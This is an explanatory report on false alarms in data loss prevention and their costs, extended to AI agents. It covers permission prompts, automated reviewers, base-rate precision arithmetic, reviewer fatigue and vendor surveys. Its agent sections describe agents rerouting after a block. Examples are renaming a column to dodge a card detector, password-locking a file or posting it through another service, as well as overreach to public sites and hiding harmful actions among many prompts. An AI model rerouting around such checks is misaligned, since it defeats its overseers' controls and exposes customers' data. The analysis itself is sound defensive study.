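# False alarms, alert fatigue and workflow cost in data loss prevention, from employees to AI agents

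## How data loss prevention works, and what blocking means for an AI agent

Data loss prevention (DLP) is software that inspects data leaving an organisation and logs, warns about or blocks whatever its rules define as sensitive, such as card numbers, health records or confidential designs. It guards against both theft and accidents, such as a payroll file sent to the wrong address. The Cloud Security Alliance's industry survey report *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) describes the software as widely deployed.

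DLP rules rely largely on surface features of the data, so they also catch harmless messages. A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless action that a check flags or blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful action that it lets through. False alarms take up time and can cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to alerts after receiving many that needed no response.

Organisations already had this problem when the senders were all employees. Some senders are now AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating other software. Agents can upload files or send emails for a user, and their makers have built checks that pause or block such actions.

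### What a rule inspects

Microsoft says its DLP product, Purview, covers email, chat, shared documents, office computers and web traffic to AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. According to Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, the software can also detect when someone on a company computer sends a file to a USB drive, printer or cloud service, or pastes sensitive text into a web form.

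A rule pairs conditions with actions. The conditions describe the content and its circumstances, especially its destination. For example, sending a customer list might trigger the rule only when the recipient's address is outside the company. To recognise content, the software combines keywords, character patterns, checksums, supporting evidence near the match and machine-learning classifiers.

Microsoft's *Credit card number* defines the built-in detector for payment cards. The detector requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check, a calculation designed to catch typing errors. The check doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, but changing the last digit to 2 gives 31, which fails. Exactly one final digit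 works for any first fifteen digits, so about one in ten arbitrary sixteen-digit numbers will pass.

A number alone yields a low-confidence match. For a high-confidence match, the detector must also find a keyword or a date in the format of an expiry date within 300 characters of the number. The keywords include "card number", but also "transaction number" and "reference number", which are ordinary terms in an order book.

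Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives its orders sixteen-digit numbers beginning with 4, as Visa card numbers do. An employee emails a haulage firm a spreadsheet of 400 orders awaiting collection. The order numbers are in a column headed "Reference number", and each has a delivery month beside it, such as 11/27. About forty of the order numbers pass the Luhn check by chance, and the delivery months look like expiry dates, so the software detects forty card numbers being sent to an outside address, even though the spreadsheet contains no card data.

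### Four responses to one spreadsheet

What happens next depends on the response an administrator has chosen. In monitor mode, the software records the violation and the email goes out. The analyst receives an alert with the employee's name and the matched content, opens the sheet, recognises order numbers and closes the case. This false alarm takes up the analyst's time, but the sender and the haulier notice nothing. If the card numbers had been real, the analyst would have learned of the leak after it had happened. Microsoft acknowledges that an alert on every match "can be noisy" and offers to group them, for example into one alert when ten emails with one card number each have left within 48 hours.

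A warning shifts the work of checking to the sender. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* explains that a notice appears above the recipients' names while the employee is still writing. The employee rereads the sheet, finds nothing wrong and presses send.

Block with override stops the email until the sender lifts the block, usually after giving a reason. Samuel Merritt University's *Microsoft DLP Emailing of Sensitive Data* describes a notice that names the type of data and lets the sender report that it is not sensitive. These small steps add up. Coeur's *User How-To* tells the mining company's staff that the override notice can take 30 to 60 seconds to appear, and that anyone who never sees it should resend the message from the web version of Outlook. An administrator can also route the message to the sender's manager, which interrupts the manager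 and makes the haulier wait. Microsoft recommends that organisations use the senders' reasons to tune the rule.

A plain block offers no such option. The employee receives a notice that the message "wasn't delivered to all recipients". The haulier doesn't get the list, so the lorry stays in the yard and the business bears the cost. The employee may ask an administrator to change the rule. Microsoft's *Sensitive information type REGEX validators and additional check* describes narrow fixes, such as excluding specific numbers or specifying how a match must begin. Exempting the haulier's whole domain would be quicker, but the rule could then miss a genuine list of cards sent to the same address.

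Many policies choose among the four responses by severity. In Microsoft's example for shared documents, fewer than five pieces of personal data shared inside the company trigger a notice, more than five trigger a block that the user can override, and more than five shared outside trigger a block with no override. Under thresholds like these, the wholesaler's spreadsheet would be blocked with no override because it has forty false matches and an outside recipient. Counting matches is meant to identify serious leaks, but it also flags long lists that are harmless.

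### The agent loop and its checkpoints

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model then either writes a final answer or proposes a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software, rather than the model, runs the call, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before control returns to the user.

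Software sits between an agent's proposed call and its execution, so a check can stop the call before anything happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first runs custom check programs, then applies rules that forbid calls, rules that require asking first, the session's permission mode and rules that allow calls, in that order. If the call is still undecided, it goes to the user or to the application running the agent. However, the text of a command does not always reveal its effects. Anthropic warns that a script can still write to a forbidden folder if it opens the files itself, and recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system confines the command while it runs. Software can also scan a tool's output before the model receives it, and the organisation's ordinary DLP can inspect traffic as it leaves the agent.

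Both companies offer several kinds of control over these calls, and the differences matter for who bears a false alarm.

A permission prompt is a request that pauses the agent until its user allows or denies one action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode shows a prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can add an allow rule, a standing permission that lets matching actions run without a prompt. OpenAI (2026) reports that its staff, when using Codex internally, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session. These shortcuts are meant to limit approval fatigue, which is alert fatigue in a person who must approve an agent's actions one by one.

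An automated reviewer is a model that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of the user. Anthropic uses one by default in interactive terminal sessions of Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional one for Codex. Anthropic's reviewer does part of the job of a DLP rule, because the actions it blocks by default include sending sensitive data to outside destinations.

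Fixed restrictions are set in advance and require no judgement when the agent acts. The most common is a network allow-list, which names the destinations an agent may reach. Codex starts with network access off. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks the text-sharing site pastebin.com and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Because an allow-list doesn't check content, it would let real card numbers through to an approved host and block a harmless order sheet sent to an unlisted one.

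Bypass mode lets an agent run without permission prompts. In Codex, one command-line option removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Claude Code's version still enforces any rules that forbid specific actions, and Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments. Administrators can disable it, but otherwise the user decides whether to turn it on. Employees have less control over DLP. Microsoft says people can turn off simple notices in the desktop versions of Word and Excel, but notices about blocks still appear and the policies still apply.

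### The same spreadsheet, sent by an agent

Now the wholesaler's employee asks an agent to upload the day's orders to the haulier's website, then goes to a meeting. The agent queries the order database, builds the spreadsheet and proposes the upload. A check using the same card detector finds the same forty numbers.

Monitoring works much the same for an agent as for an employee: the upload succeeds and an analyst dismisses the alert later. A warning is harder to adapt because someone has to read it. If it appears on the employee's screen, it goes unread until the meeting ends. If the software passes it to the model, the model receives it as one more piece of text. Block with override becomes a permission prompt, and the orders wait for the employee, as the lorry did earlier. An automated reviewer can avoid this wait if it correctly identifies the order numbers. Some runs have no user to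 ask. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code's non-interactive runs, there is normally no prompt to fall back on after repeated blocks, so the action does not run and the agent keeps working.

A plain block refuses the agent's action and returns a denial as the result. Anthropic writes that after a denial, Claude "typically attempts a different approach" or reports that it could not proceed. The agent might ask the employee, or send a sheet without the order numbers. It might rename the column to "Order" and spell out the months, which would leave only low-confidence matches. It might also lock the file with a password or post it through another service.

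All of these except asking are rerouting, which means pursuing the same goal by another path after a denial, whether or not anyone permits that path. Calling an action rerouting does not imply that it is wrong. Renaming the column heading is harmless in a sheet of order numbers, but the same edit would help to hide a list of real card numbers. Posting the orders on a public file-sharing site would be overreach, an agent action that goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Overreach can also occur without a prior denial.

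Several differences between the two senders could make the experience of offices a poor guide to agents. Each leaves a question for the evidence:

- An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on a single request. Does a rate of false alarms that employees put up with become unworkable at that volume?
- A DLP alert names the employee, and Microsoft can pass serious incidents to a system that tracks risky insiders. Embarrassment and fear of discipline may therefore restrain a person who is tempted to get round a block. Does anything take their place when the sender is an agent, and does the user who answers for it watch more closely?
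- A denial becomes input to the agent's next step. How often does the agent stop, ask or reroute, and how often does the new route defeat the purpose of the rule?
- The user may be absent. Does the task wait or fail, and do users who have come back to stalled work respond with broad allow rules or bypass mode?

### Counting false alarms

Comparing checks requires a few standard measures. The invented counts below describe 10,000 outgoing actions, of which 100 are real leaks.

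| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of checked actions that are real leaks (100 of 10,000, or 1%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check flags (198 of 9,900, or 2%). Precision is the share of alerts that are correct (80 of 278, or about 29%). The other 71% of alerts are false, even though the false-positive rate is only 2%, and this share grows as leaks become rarer. The 20 harmful actions in the "let through" column are the false negatives.

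Such figures depend on the unit counted. The wholesaler's spreadsheet is one false positive if the unit is an email and forty if the unit is a matched number. An agent that tries the upload three times may add three more denials for a single harmless task.

They also depend on who decides what counts as harmless. When a sender overrides a block, Microsoft records "False Positive" separately from "Recipient Entitled" and "Manager Approved". A shop that sends real card numbers to its payment processor would fall under "Recipient Entitled", because the detector identified the data correctly but the transfer was legitimate. That block is a false positive when measured by harm, though a test of only whether the detector recognised card numbers would count it as correct.

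## Theory: why most alerts about rare leaks are false, and when more review makes things worse

Even though leaks made up 1% of the 10,000 actions in the invented example above, 71% of the alerts were false. When an agent makes hundreds of calls for one request, most are routine, so leaks are likely to be a much smaller share of its actions. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows that when break-ins to computers are rare, the false-positive rate largely determines whether an alert from monitoring software is worth reading.

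### From base rate to precision

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate (the share of real leaks that the check flags) and f the false-positive rate. Out of N actions, N × b are leaks, and the check flags N × b × d of them. The remaining N × (1 − b) actions are harmless, and it flags a fraction f of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts cancels N:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

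This is Bayes' theorem applied to alerts. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring the base rate, b, and treating a test's accuracy as the chance that its alarm is right. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

Suppose an organisation's agents take one million checked actions, of which 100 would leak data, an assumed base rate of 0.01%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports 94.3% detection on artificial leak attempts and 0.4% false positives on employees' real traffic. At those rates, the check would flag about 94 of the 100 leaks and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless actions. Its precision would be about 2.3%, or one real leak in every 43 alerts.

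The check is fairly good. Before an alert, the odds that an action is a leak are 1 to 9,999. An alert multiplies those odds by d/f, about 236, which raises them to roughly 1 to 42.

The quick first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, used alone, flags 8.5% of harmless actions. If it still caught 94.3% of leaks, the million actions would produce about 85,000 false alerts, and precision would be 0.11%, or one real leak in 900 alerts. Even catching all 100 leaks would raise precision only to 0.12%. For half the alerts to be real leaks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,600 harmless actions, 42 times lower than 0.4%.

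Axelsson reached a similarly strict requirement from a small office network with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 events, about two in three of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms would be real. Several detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

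Precision can be calculated once the rates are given, but how much of it people need to keep paying attention has to be measured. Axelsson thought that most operators would have lost faith by the time half the alarms were false, but based this on research on power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on intrusion detection.

### How rare are leaks?

Base rates are rarely known precisely, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. In the following figures, the detection rate stays at 94.3%.

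| Assumed share of leaks | Precision at 0.4% false positives | Precision at 8.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.3% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.24% | 0.011% |

Test sets usually contain a high share of attacks, because researchers need enough of them to measure detection. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to hijack a model. One detector's precision is 89.3% with nine harmless inputs per attack, but falls to 7.0% with 999.

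Uber's experience shows that alerts about agents can be right more often than one time in 43. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors agent sessions on more than 7,200 of the company's machines. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts sent to them to be real incidents and 49% to be false. The other 17% correctly detected activity that was not malicious, mostly the company's own security tests. Automated screening had already filtered these alerts, so the 34% is not a base rate. But the paper does report that exposed credentials and other data leaks were relatively common, while other kinds of attack were exceedingly rare.

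A second check at Uber looks for passwords and access keys in prompts before they reach the agent, using character patterns and a measure of randomness. Of the 212 distinct items it flagged across hundreds of thousands of sessions, 206 were real credentials. The six false matches amount to at most a few per 100,000 sessions, close to the rate Axelsson called for, which is why precision was high even though credentials were rare. This result is weak evidence that DLP rules would work as well for customer lists or unreleased designs, which lack the distinctive format that access keys often have.

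Precision also depends on the mix of harmless actions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector at an attack rate of 2%. Its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% were deliberately difficult cases, and 3.9% when all were difficult cases. A false-positive rate measured on one company's traffic may therefore be wrong for another's.

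*Evaluating Deception* suggests checking only high-value decisions, which raises the base rate among the actions checked. This reduces false alerts only if some of them came from the actions that are no longer checked. Suppose that 50,000 of the million actions send data outside the company and that these include all 100 leaks. If the false-positive rate stays at 0.4%, checking only those actions produces about 200 false alerts instead of 4,000, and precision rises to 32%. But uploads and emails look more like leaks than file reads do, so their false-positive rate may be higher. If all 4,000 false alerts came from the 50,000 outgoing actions, the rate among those actions would be 8%, and checking only them would leave precision unchanged. The narrower check would save computing time, but the analyst would have just as many alerts to read.

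### How false blocks accumulate over a task

Precision matters most to the person reading alerts. The user waiting for an agent to finish a job cares more about whether a false block will interrupt it. If each harmless action has a chance f of being blocked, independently of the others, then it gets through with probability 1 − f, and n such actions all get through with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false block is:

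1 − (1 − f)^n

If errors are independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% gives a run of 200 checked actions a 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%, chance of at least one false block. The chance is 18% for 50 actions and 87% for 500. At a rate of 8.5%, the chance reaches about half after eight actions, and a run of 200 would almost never finish without a false block. Keeping the risk to 5% over 200 actions would require a false-positive rate of about one in 3,900.

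False alarms are probably not independent, because they share causes. In the wholesaler's case, order numbers that trigger a false alarm on the first upload will probably trigger one on the second. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this clustering in simulated workplaces where one agent pressed another to reveal a secret. Before each output, a classifier read the second agent's internal activity and predicted whether that agent was about to reveal the secret. Raghav set the alarm to flag 5% of calls in harmless control runs. Runs in which the agent never revealed the secret had a median of 23 checked calls. For that number of calls, the formula predicts at least one flag in 69% of runs, but only 59% had one, because flags clustered in the same runs.

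Clustering leaves the average number of false blocks unchanged but concentrates them in fewer tasks. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a task of 200 actions has 0.8 false blocks on average. If blocks always came in fours, one task in five would have four and the rest none. Clustering also affects safeguards that count denials. Anthropic describes Claude Code handing over to the user after three denials in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of any given three consecutive actions all being falsely blocked would be about 1 in 16 million, but an agent retrying the same harmless spreadsheet could reach three denials within minutes.

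If a block stops the whole run, the threshold has to account for this accumulation, so it misses more leaks. Raghav's classifier caught 31 of 38 leaking calls at the original setting. With a threshold strict enough to flag only about one in twenty of the runs where the agent never gave in, it caught 10 of the 38 leaking runs.

Requiring two checks to agree can remove most false alarms if the checks are independent. If each had 94.3% detection and a 0.4% false-positive rate, they would agree on 89 of the 100 leaks in the million actions and on only 16 harmless ones, a precision of 85%. The difficulty, as before, is independence. Raghav paired the classifier with a text-based check on the same input, again allowing about one run in twenty to be flagged. The best pairing caught nine leaking runs, while the classifier alone caught ten. At such strict settings, the text check missed most leaks,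 so requiring agreement discarded correct alarms. Raghav suggests a second reviewer with different information, such as a person or a check on the drafted reply.

### When a block is worth its cost

A precision of 2.3% does not by itself make blocking a mistake. Let p be the probability that a particular action is a leak, Cf the cost of a false block and Cl the cost of a leak. Blocking does damage only if the action was harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × Cf. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × Cl. Blocking is cheaper when p × Cl is greater than (1 − p) × Cf, which rearranges to:

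p > Cf / (Cf + Cl)

At a precision of 2.3%, blocking every flagged action is worthwhile if a leak does more than about 42 times as much harm as a false block. At 0.11%, the multiple is about 900. *Evaluating Deception* makes the same point about telephone fraud, where more false alarms may be justified when the response is a call back before a large transfer than when it is blocking routine calls.

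A false block can cost much less when it stops an agent rather than a person. Anthropic writes that a false positive "costs a single retry", after which the agent usually finds another way to do the work. If that retry costs ten cents in computing, a flagged action is worth blocking whenever a leak would cost more than about $4. If the block interrupts a person and costs $25 in lost time and concentration, the threshold rises to about $1,060. If nobody answers and the haulier's lorry stands idle at a cost of $500, it rises to about $21,000. These prices are invented, but they show why the same detector might reasonably block an agent outright and only warn an employee.

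The saving depends on two conditions. First, the agent must have a harmless alternative that the check will allow. The wholesaler's haulier needs the order numbers, so a retry with the same sheet fails again, and the false block costs as much as the idle lorry. Second, the block must hold when the action really is a leak, which is less likely if the agent can easily change course. If the agent gets a fraction r of blocked leaks out by another route, blocking prevents only (1 − r) of the loss, and the threshold becomes Cf / (Cf + (1 − r) × Cl). If half of the blocked leaks escape, a leak would have to cost 85 times as much as a false block to justify blocking, instead of 42.

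When real incidents are rare, acting on every alert and ignoring every alert both work poorly. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a compromise for handling suspected hackers. Waiting offers less protection against a leak, since a single upload may complete it. For an AI agent, the usual compromise is to ask a person before the upload runs, but the cost rule as written assumes that the person answers correctly however many questions they have already been asked.

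### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, software called a guard gives each action proposed by a coding agent a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the guard escalates the rest to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold lets fewer dangerous actions run unseen but gives the reviewer more to read.

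Turan wrote and labelled 125 test actions, deliberately favouring hard cases. They include disguised commands to delete files, as well as alarming but harmless commands such as deleting a folder of downloaded software packages. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, then assigned a cost to each decision:

| Turan's label | Run automatically | Escalated to the reviewer |
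|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

If every action is either safe or should be blocked, these penalties favour escalation once the probability that it should be blocked exceeds 2%. The guard used a small Anthropic model for unclear cases, but it could not separate the hard cases well enough to stay below that level. The policy with the lowest total penalty was therefore to escalate almost everything. Turan notes that this outcome results from the 50-to-1 ratio and would change with a milder one.

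The table prices the decision to escalate as though the reviewer always got it right. Turan then modelled a reviewer whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and on a capacity C:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, reaching 50% at the fiftieth and 20% at the sixty-fifth, and then stays there.

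If a dangerous upload is the agent's hundredth action and the guard has escalated everything, the reviewer has a 20% chance of stopping it. If the guard escalates only one action in four, including the upload, the upload is the twenty-fifth action reviewed and the reviewer is certain to stop it. But a guard that escalates less may fail to escalate the upload, in which case nobody sees it. Turan's simulation adds up both kinds of miss at each threshold.

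At a capacity of 25, the best policy escalated 64% of actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when everything was escalated. At a capacity of 50, the best policy escalated 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when everything was escalated. This drop in detection under heavier escalation would also allow an attacker to hide one harmful request among many harmless ones.

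This result depends largely on the order of the reviews. Under the formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so an extra review of a risky action always has some value. The harm comes from safe actions that arrive earlier and use up the reviewer's attention. A DLP analyst can sort a queue of recorded alerts and read the riskiest first, so adding low-risk alerts to the end would not reduce what the analyst catches at the top. A person answering an agent's permission prompts has to take them in the order they arrive, so more review is more likely to backfire with prompts than with a sorted queue.

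Turan acknowledges that results worsen past the optimum because the model assumes a reviewer whose performance only declines. No human reviewer took part, and Turan chose the slope, floor and capacities without fitting them to anyone's behaviour. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, even overnight. Anthropic also reports that users pay less attention to each prompt as approvals mount, but that supports only the direction of the curve. To decide whether to show fewer prompts, an organisation would need to know whether the turning point comes after 25 or 2,500.

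The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions in three personas: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance reviewer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called all but 38 of the actions safe, and the cautious one all but 80, while Turan's own labels count 83 as dangerous. The share of dangerous actions that gets through would change depending on which labels are used. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the personas did.

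Turan's mixture is also far from ordinary traffic, since two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 in the example above. The 64% escalation rate is therefore not a suitable guide for settings, because at realistic base rates it would mean asking about a vast number of harmless actions. Turan's claim is about the shape of the curve, and it holds only if reviewers tire noticeably within the number of prompts they actually receive.

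### Compliance as a limited budget

Turan's reviewer keeps answering, but less well. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008), an older study of office security, describes people who decide to stop cooperating. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the effort and benefit to themselves, including effort they expected later, against what they thought the organisation gained or lost. Beautement and colleagues concluded that people comply up to a threshold, after which compliance falls, and that managers should treat willingness to comply like a financial budget.

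On this view, false alarms from one control can weaken another. An employee who has spent the morning lifting mistaken blocks on order sheets may have little patience left for a rule about encrypting laptops, even if that rule is sound. The interviews show how employees explain their choices, but 17 people are too few to establish the budget's size or whether an hour of prompts uses more of it than an hour of password changes. *Comply or die is dead* later drew on interviews with 126 employees and again found that people saw security as conflicting with productive work.

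Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring security advice is often rational. Everyone spends effort following the advice, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit. Herley's test is that advice is worthwhile only if the effort it takes is less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This applies the cost rule to a whole population over a year.

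Suppose an attack hits 1% of users annually and each victim loses ten hours. Advice that prevented every such attack would save time overall only if following it took each user less than 0.98 seconds a day. For phishing, Herley used an estimate that 0.37% of users fall victim each year. At ten hours per victim, the expected loss is 2.2 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times the expected loss.

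Herley's extreme example was browser warnings about invalid website certificates. As far as Herley could determine, practically all of these warnings were false alarms, because fraudulent sites either used no certificate or had a valid one. Herley still did not recommend abolishing certificates. They may be why attackers avoid the route that the warnings cover, so a check that never produces a true alert could still be preventing harm. The same could be true of a DLP rule that never catches a thief because employees know it is there.

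The same argument applies to agents, except that the user who answers the prompts may not bear most of the loss from a leak. Suppose a user answers 40 permission prompts a day at ten seconds each, which takes about 24 hours over 220 working days. If the prompts reduce the annual chance of a leak by one percentage point, a leak would have to take up about 2,400 hours of the user's time, more than a working year, before answering them saved the user any time. Such a user has good reason to choose bypass mode. But the employer, or the customers whose records leak, may lose far more than the value of those 2,400 hours.

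Herley saw the same division in online banking, where banks usually refunded the victims, so users had little financial reason to make an effort. The calculation also depends on average harm, but Herley complained that security experts quote the worst case. When leaks are rare but ruinous, a few extreme cases can dominate the average, and a tally of ordinary incidents may miss them. To persuade users to keep the prompts on, an organisation can reduce the 24 hours by asking less often, or give users a larger share of the loss. Telling users how bad a leak could be doesn't change their calculation unless they expect to bear the consequences.

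## Surveys and interviews: what happened to data loss prevention rules in organisations

If Herley is right, people will resist a check that burdens them more than it helps them. Surveys of organisations with DLP report resistance, many false alarms and many disabled checks. However, DLP vendors sponsored all four surveys below, and many of the figures are respondents' estimates. Interviews with security analysts and logs of developers' decisions give firmer evidence, but about related kinds of security software.

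### Four surveys and their sponsors

The most recent survey is the Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era*, released on 9 October 2026 and sponsored by Jazz, a DLP company. MIND (2025), another DLP company, published a survey conducted by the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group. Cyberhaven, a third DLP company, surveyed security leaders for *The DLP Disconnect* (2025). The largest and oldest survey is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Data loss prevention and data security survey* (2023), which the security company Netskope financed.

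| Survey | Sponsor | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2026 | Jazz | 433 IT and security professionals | The most significant data loss incident | 16% of those who had lost data said DLP blocked it before the data left |
| MIND, 2025 | MIND | 100 senior IT and security decision-makers in the US | DLP alerts inspected within 24 hours | 47% were false positives |
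| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Cyberhaven | 300 information security leaders | DLP alerts in general | 51% were false positives, on average |
| Cyberhaven, 2025 | Cyberhaven | The same 300 | Whether employees "are always trying to bypass our DLP" | 60% said yes |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 2023 | Netskope | 2,673 IT and security professionals | Challenges in managing DLP | 29% cited management difficulties and 19% too many false positives |

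The complaints fit what the sponsors sell. Jazz advertises investigated answers in place of alerts, MIND promises a "dramatic reduction of false positives", and Cyberhaven offers up to 90% fewer. Netskope sells a combined cloud service, and the leading complaint in its survey was that DLP is hard to manage. The answers may still be true, since companies may design products around real complaints, but a sponsor can influence which complaints a questionnaire lists. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Nearly One Third of Organizations Are Struggling to Manage Cumbersome Data Loss* (2023), the press release for the older survey, states that sponsors have no added influence on the development of its content. According to the full report, Netskope helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the results.

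The 16% figure describes organisations' most significant data losses, not the share of all leaks that DLP stops. Suppose a company's software blocks 95 of 100 attempted leaks. The company will probably name one of the five that got out as its most significant loss, because a blocked leak rarely becomes anyone's worst incident. Software that stopped 95% of leaks could therefore score close to zero on this question. The figure also represents a small number of people. Mitchell (2026), in *Most DLP tools catch data loss only after exfiltration*, reports that 73% of the organisations had at least one confirmed incident in the previous two years. If those were the respondents who answered, 16% is about 50 people. Mitchell's headline is also too strong, since the other 84% may include incidents that no DLP tool detected.

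In the same survey, only 29% of respondents said they could routinely produce a 30-day report of sensitive data sent to generative AI tools, although these tools were the risk respondents selected most often. Many organisations evidently lack ready records for at least this channel, so their answers about it are probably based on impressions.

### How many alerts were false?

MIND and Cyberhaven both estimate that about half of alerts are false. This is plausible, since Uber's analysts, who judged each alert individually, classed 49% of alerts about AI agents as false. But MIND's figure covers only alerts that staff inspected within a day. Staff probably open the most serious alerts first, so the share of false alerts among the rest could be higher or lower.

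MIND also reports that 92% of alerts were left for more than 24 hours, were false or were not remediated. Staff therefore inspected the other 8% promptly, found them to be real and dealt with them. If staff dealt with every real alert they inspected promptly, this 8% of all alerts is the same group as the 53% of inspected alerts that were not false. Staff would then have inspected about 15% of all alerts within a day (8% real and 7% false), and the other 85% would have waited longer. On this reading, most of the 92% is backlog, and the figure gives little support to the company's statement elsewhere in the release that a majority of alerts are false positives.

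The form of the question matters as much as the sample. In the 2023 survey, the four leading challenges add up to 81%, which suggests that each respondent could choose only one. If so, the 19% who chose false alarms would not include someone who was annoyed by them but more annoyed by software upgrades. In contrast, *The cost of false positives in DSPM* (Cohen, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 73% named false positives as their leading challenge. That survey covered threat detection in general, and Cohen co-founded a company that sells data-discovery software.

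Cyberhaven asked respondents whether they agreed with some strongly worded statements. For example, 61% agreed that they woke up every day to new problems caused by their "clunky DLP". People often agree with statements they are given, and these left little room for a mild opinion. The 60% who said employees are always trying to bypass DLP were security leaders describing other people. Their answer shows widespread suspicion or frustration among leaders, but it does not measure how many employees tried, how often, or whether they succeeded.

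Organisations kept using DLP despite the complaints. TechTarget's *DLP in the GenAI Era* describes it as the top priority for data security spending in a 2025 survey of more than 1,300 decision-makers. A separate survey of 370 professionals found that organisations were switching between products. Buyers seem to have blamed their existing tools more than the idea of checking outgoing data.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

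Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, studied security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack. They interviewed 21 staff at seven centres, five of them in the UK, and separately surveyed 20 practitioners. The paper does not promote any vendor's product. The analysts' tools mostly detect intruders, so the findings apply to DLP only by analogy.

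The 99% in the title comes from one lead analyst, who added that the team still had to look at every alarm. An incident responder at another centre said that many such alarms are "benign triggers", in which a rule matches what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate. For example, one common rule detects vulnerable versions of Java. Many companies knowingly keep old versions because their business depends on them, so the rule correctly raises many alarms that nobody will act on.

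In DLP, an alert raised when the shop sends real card numbers to its payment processor is a benign trigger. A better card detector would not prevent that alert, though it could stop the false alarms about the wholesaler's order numbers.

Some alarms are harder to classify. One manager described a customer that apparently sells a folding "drop table". In database language, the same words are a command to delete a table, and attackers sometimes enter such commands into web forms. Each sale therefore set off an attack alarm, and the centre could not switch off the rule without missing real attacks. The words matched the rule, but they were not a database command. Whether this counts as a false alarm or a benign trigger depends on whether the rule is supposed to detect words or attacks.

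Analysts often resolved alarms with knowledge that the software lacked. One team investigated heavy traffic between a customer and another company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another analyst had been misled when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because of the local working week. At a third centre, a lot of unusual traffic came from a new security tool. Nobody had told the analysts about the deployment, although the networking team sat next to them. An automated reviewer of an agent's uploads would need to get similar information about the business before deciding.

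Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers. Their evidence is thin, because it combines one analyst's estimate with the experience of staff at other centres, and nobody sorted a sample of alarms into the two groups. In their survey, 14 of the 20 practitioners agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. Estimates of how many alerts were real varied widely. One respondent said one in every 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, while another said 50 in every 200.

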